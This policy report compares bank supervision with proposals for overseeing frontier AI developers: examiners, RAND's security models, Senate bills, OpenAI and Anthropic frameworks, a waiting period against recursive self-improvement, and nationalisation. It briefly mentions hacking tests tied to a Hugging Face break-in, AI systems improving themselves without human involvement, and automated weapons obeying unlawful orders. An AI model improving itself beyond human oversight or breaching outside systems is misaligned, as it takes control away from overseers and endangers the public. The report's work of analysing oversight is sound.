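Banking has agreed measures of soundness. If a bank's tangible equity, roughly what its owners would have left after paying its debts, falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must normally close it or take control within 90 days. These measures are useful but imperfect. The rules let SVB leave some losses on its bonds out of its official capital, which would otherwise have been $1.9 billion lower. AI has no comparable number that examiners could use to judge when a developer has become unsafe. The share of AI-written research code that staff review, or the number of times agents reach outside systems, could be a start. A developer could change how it counts these, as SVB changed its model, so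 examiners would need to see the raw logs.

Examiners also need legal power to order changes. If an examiner had been at OpenAI in June 2026 and had objected to continuing the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, no American law would have let them stop the tests. SVB's supervisors could not finish a memorandum in seven months, so an AI examiner would need authority to pause a test immediately, and someone more senior would quickly review the decision afterwards.

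Finding enough qualified people may be the hardest part. The Fed had 15 full-time staff supervising SVB by the end of 2022. Assigning the same number to each of six frontier developers would take 90 specialists. At $300,000 each for pay and expenses, they would cost $27 million a year, nearly three times the reported budget of the American testing centre. Developers can pay their best researchers far more than $300,000, so a good examiner would regularly get job offers from the company they supervise.

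## Proposals to put officials inside AI companies or bring development under the state

No American law lets officials examine an AI developer the way they examine a bank, and a developer may refuse government testing. Researchers, senators and developers have proposed closer ties with the government, ranging from shared intelligence about hackers to a laboratory under the president's command. They disagree about what officials should see, what officials should be able to stop, and who should answer for officials' decisions.

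### RAND's four models for securing AI

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems that make companies follow security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their report for the research organisation RAND is about protecting AI models from theft, tampering and misuse. It outlines four arrangements, which run from the loosest to the closest:

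1. Self-regulation with government help. Companies choose their own security measures. Agencies share intelligence about attackers, help vet staff and try to break into a company's systems to find weak points. Officials can't stop anything.
2. An industry certifying body. Developers agree on standards, outside auditors check them, and a committee can withdraw a company's certificate. The body answers mainly to the industry.
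3. Authorisation for federal use. A developer that wants government customers must pass an outside assessment. The General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, can suspend its authorisation.
4. Enforced standards. Congress creates an AI Safety and Security Institute within the Commerce Department. Its inspectors visit companies, test their defences and read quarterly risk reports, and it can fine a company or suspend its operations.

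Mitch and colleagues expect enforced standards to bring the most security and the widest compliance, at the highest cost to industry. Federal authorisation ranks in the middle because a company can avoid it by giving up government sales. If the required security cost $400 million, for example, a developer earning $200 million a year from federal contracts would save money by dropping them, and its model weights would be no safer. A certifying body has even less leverage, since a company without a certificate loses only some reputation. However, engineers may take rules more seriously if their own industry wrote them.

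The older systems worked best when they had a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. American AI oversight has some of these, but they are spread across different institutions. California can fine a developer but has no inspectors. The federal testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), can examine models but cannot require anything of their developers.

The legal authority also has to last. From 2007, federal inspectors checked whether high-risk chemical plants could keep terrorists out. Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, and the inspectors lost their right to enter the plants even though the chemicals were as dangerous as before.

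Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but that an industry scheme may be enough if the risks are more modest. A narrower argument for strict standards is that they offer the best chance of keeping out a foreign state's hackers, whose theft would hurt the developer as well as the public.

### The Warner and Hawley-Blumenthal bills

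Two Senate bills would make testing, which is now voluntary, a legal requirement. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wants to create an AI Safety Board. Developers would have to give the board access to a model 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

The 45 days could allow less time for testing before a public launch than the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order, because the order counts back from the day that trusted partners receive the model. If the public launch came a month later, testing could start about 60 days before it under the order, but only 45 days before it under a law that counted back from the launch.

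On September 29, the day company leaders signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the failed request shows little about how many senators support it.

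In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a bill that would make the Energy Department review advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not lawfully put the system on the market and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

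If officials held a model's weights, they could test it without the developer seeing their questions, but the weights could then be stolen from the government as well as from the developer. The Energy Department has experience protecting secrets, since its laboratories guard nuclear weapons designs and employ scientists with the necessary clearances. It has no power over export controls and does not buy for the Pentagon, so a developer would have somewhat less reason to fear that a bad test result would count against it in export or defense purchasing decisions.

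Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

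Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever the Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a compulsory scheme would need votes from many Republicans like Hawley.

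### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The developers have also offered their own plans. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on June 2, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described the proposal as an early draft.

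| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | CAISI, and private assessors it certifies | An independent evaluator, or eventually a government agency | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company |
| What they see | Models and safeguards before public release, with periodic checks on internal models | The most capable models and unredacted risk reports | Safety practices and risk controls, with roughly an employee's access |
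| What government can stop | Nothing | Releases, and in extreme cases the use of a model already on sale | Releases, internal use and training |
| Who answers for the decision | The developer | An agency, subject to the courts | Government, under a defined administrative process |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong | They stay, and most may be stricter |

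OpenAI proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models but leaving the release decision to the developer. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 45 days, each evaluation takes 30, and CAISI can handle two at a time. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two on day 30 and the next two on day 60, after the deadline. Three of the five models could go on sale without a finished evaluation. Developers in a close race tend to launch at similar times, so this could happen often.

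Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan that borrows its title. Khan sees some value in not letting a single government censor control what a company releases to its customers. But for the worst risks, OpenAI's plan relies on publicity beforehand and lawsuits afterwards, and a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

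Khan also warns against overriding state laws too early. California's law already works to some degree, but the federal tests that would replace it don't exist yet. If Congress overrode the state laws first, developers could be subject to neither state laws nor federal tests for several years.

Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident would fix a flaw in those state laws by including any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would still have 15 days to report the theft, which is three times as long as the EU's Code of Practice allows and long enough for a thief to sell several copies.

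Under Anthropic's framework, each large developer would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. A company that can choose its evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests several remedies, including government ratings, random assignment and a common industry fund to pay evaluators. Khan proposes a simpler solution, in which officials do the evaluations themselves. Private assessors make sense when a government has too many companies to check, but there are only about five frontier developers.

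Private evaluators do have one advantage over officials, which is greater freedom to publish. Anthropic would let them publish criticism of a company as long as they protected confidential information, while a government tester with a security clearance usually needs permission to publish anything. Using both may be best, since officials can compare a model's answers with classified facts and outsiders can tell the public whether the company's risk report is honest.

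Anthropic's proposed framework would let an agency block a model only for specific failures, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency might have to sue first, with a faster process for emergencies. On June 12, two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreigners from its newest models. Under the framework, officials would have needed an evaluator's finding or another listed violation, and Anthropic could have asked a court for a quick review.

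### Evaluators inside the company and a wait between models

Amodei's November plan covers models that a company never sells. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could stop either activity. The June order gives the government no comparable power.

Evaluators with roughly an employee's access to safety work could tell officials when to use that power. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could read an internal alarm the day it went off and ask the engineers about it, instead of waiting three months for a summary. But evaluators who spend every day at a company may come to share its outlook, as some bank examiners did. If they worked for a private organisation, they would also be less accountable to Congress than an agency head, whom it can summon to explain a missed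 warning.

The most unusual part of the plan is a limit on how fast AI development can proceed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human involvement. One way would be a waiting period before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model.

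The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI makes research. Suppose each new model needs 90 days to produce its successor once it is allowed to help. With no wait, a company would produce about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to about 2.4, and a 90-day wait to two.

If AI shortened the work on each generation to ten days, a company with no wait would produce 36 generations a year. A company with Anthropic's 14-day wait would produce about 15, and one with a 90-day wait would produce fewer than four. The rule would therefore slow companies more if AI took over the research than it would while people do most of it. Older models could keep helping during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller in practice.

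A developer could get around the rule by improving its models in small steps. If the law set the trigger at a 10 percent gain on some test, ten gains of 9 percent each would more than double the score without triggering a waiting period. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. They would also need evaluators inside the company, because outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the company's research code.

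On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This is stricter in principle than OpenAI's June framework, which gave the government no power to block anything.

Time is much easier to measure than intelligence or safety, so officials could enforce a waiting period by checking dates in the company's records. But the wait would end after 90 days even if nobody had made the model any safer. A threshold could hold back a dangerous model for as long as necessary, if somebody could define the threshold and judge the proof. Under Amodei's plan, officials would need the separate blocking power to hold back a model that was still unsafe after 90 days.

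Others think the plan is too mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of its elements but considers Anthropic's safety standards "still woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible and could let authoritarian states take the lead. Alongside the American rules, he wants tighter controls on chips going to China and better protection of model weights.

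### The dispute over regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a company helps write rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, though the phrase can also describe an examiner who grows too close to a company. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

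Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of the companies Sacks wants to protect. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

His objection is stronger for a company that has just crossed those thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a developer earning $20 billion and 4 percent from one earning $500 million. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it enters the frontier tier. The government could remove most of this burden by paying for evaluations itself or by charging developers in proportion to their revenue.

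VandeHei and Allen instead reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter. If those advocates are right, exempting small developers would protect competition but leave some dangerous models unchecked. A test based on what a model can do would catch those models, but it would also bring back the compliance costs for small companies that Sacks complains about.

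A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for different rules from those Amodei and OpenAI propose. Amodei opposes any law that would weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and he would let states go further than Congress in most areas. OpenAI's framework is a little closer to what a self-protective company would want because it would have Congress replace state laws, though it too rejects blanket immunity.

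The speed limit could still favour whoever is ahead. The leader would keep its place if every developer had to wait after improving on its own last model, but rivals could catch up if the wait applied only to a model well beyond the best in the industry. Amodei's outline refers to "significantly greater capabilities", and legislators would have to decide which models a new one is compared with.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports another argument Sacks had made in September, that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. This is true of any one company, and Anthropic has since postponed training its next model from November to January. But a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, and its rivals may pass it. Stanton quotes Amodei's answer that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The companies also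 risk an antitrust case if they agree to slow down together, which gives them a practical reason to want a law.

People who favour regulation worry about industry influence too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no rules, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Khan explains how the industry could keep its influence even under a neutral law. There is no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement, and whoever defines the measure largely decides which models count as dangerous. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one together with the developers.

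Most of the experts work at the companies, so officials can't avoid this by shutting the companies out. They could publish the proposed measures, ask outside researchers to look for ways to game them, and decide the final wording themselves. They would also need enough specialists of their own to recognise a bad suggestion. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its reported budget.

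### Development under state control

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground. He adds that AI may come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter control. Others already think private companies should not be in charge of AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers and cloud companies to join more or less voluntarily and to work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Officials would no longer depend on company reports, and the president would head the chain of command.

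Aschenbrenner's main argument was about security. He thought no start-up could protect its secrets from Chinese intelligence and that a private chief executive should not command a technology that could decide a war. He also expected a secure American lead to allow more time for safety work.

His forecast has come partly true. The NSA tests unreleased models, and the government helps decide who gets early access to some of them. But the developers still own their models, raise their own money and choose their own research.

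In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the highest priority for their supplies under defence rules. It did not say who would run the programme or who could stop it. Companies could therefore have received a great deal of public money without giving officials much more information.

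The wartime Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for state control. The army directed the work, and private contractors such as DuPont built and ran major plants. Despite strict security, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Harry Truman became vice president in January 1945 but learned the details only after he became president that April, so he was poorly placed to question the project before then.

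Merging developers would leave fewer places from which to steal model weights. If each of five companies had a 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23 percent. A single project might face a 10 percent risk because every foreign agency would concentrate on it. Theft would then be less likely, but a successful thief would get the combined work of all five companies.

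Rival governments might also react before the project succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would not let the United States build a decisive weapon unopposed, and might sabotage the project. A private race carries some of the same danger, but the purpose of an openly military programme is harder to deny.

State control would also remove a developer's ability to refuse the government. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's contract terms in early 2026. Researchers inside a government project could resign, but no company could withhold the model. Amodei warns in the June essay that automated weapons might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would question. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, likewise treats the concentration of power as a leading argument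 against a merger, because competing developers can check each other and the government.

A classified project would also receive less outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can test a commercial model, but they would have no product to test if the work were classified. Journalists can talk to a company's staff, often at some risk to the staff, but an employee who described a classified project's failures to a reporter could go to prison. Congress would depend on briefings from the people it was supposed to oversee.

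The government could take control of some decisions and leave the rest to the companies. Convergence Analysis's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) describes this as more likely than a full takeover, with Washington gradually combining different powers over the developers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows for both, since it would direct the Energy Department to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

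One way for a government to take partial control of a company is through a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can block decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI developer might cover the sale of the company, the transfer of its model weights or the start of a very large training run. Officials would still need evaluators inside the company to tell them when a training run was dangerous. President Trump holds the U.S. Steel veto while he is in office, and an AI developer under the same arrangement would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with him. A veto held by a regulator, with published grounds and a right of appeal, would be slower to use but much harder to use for political favours.
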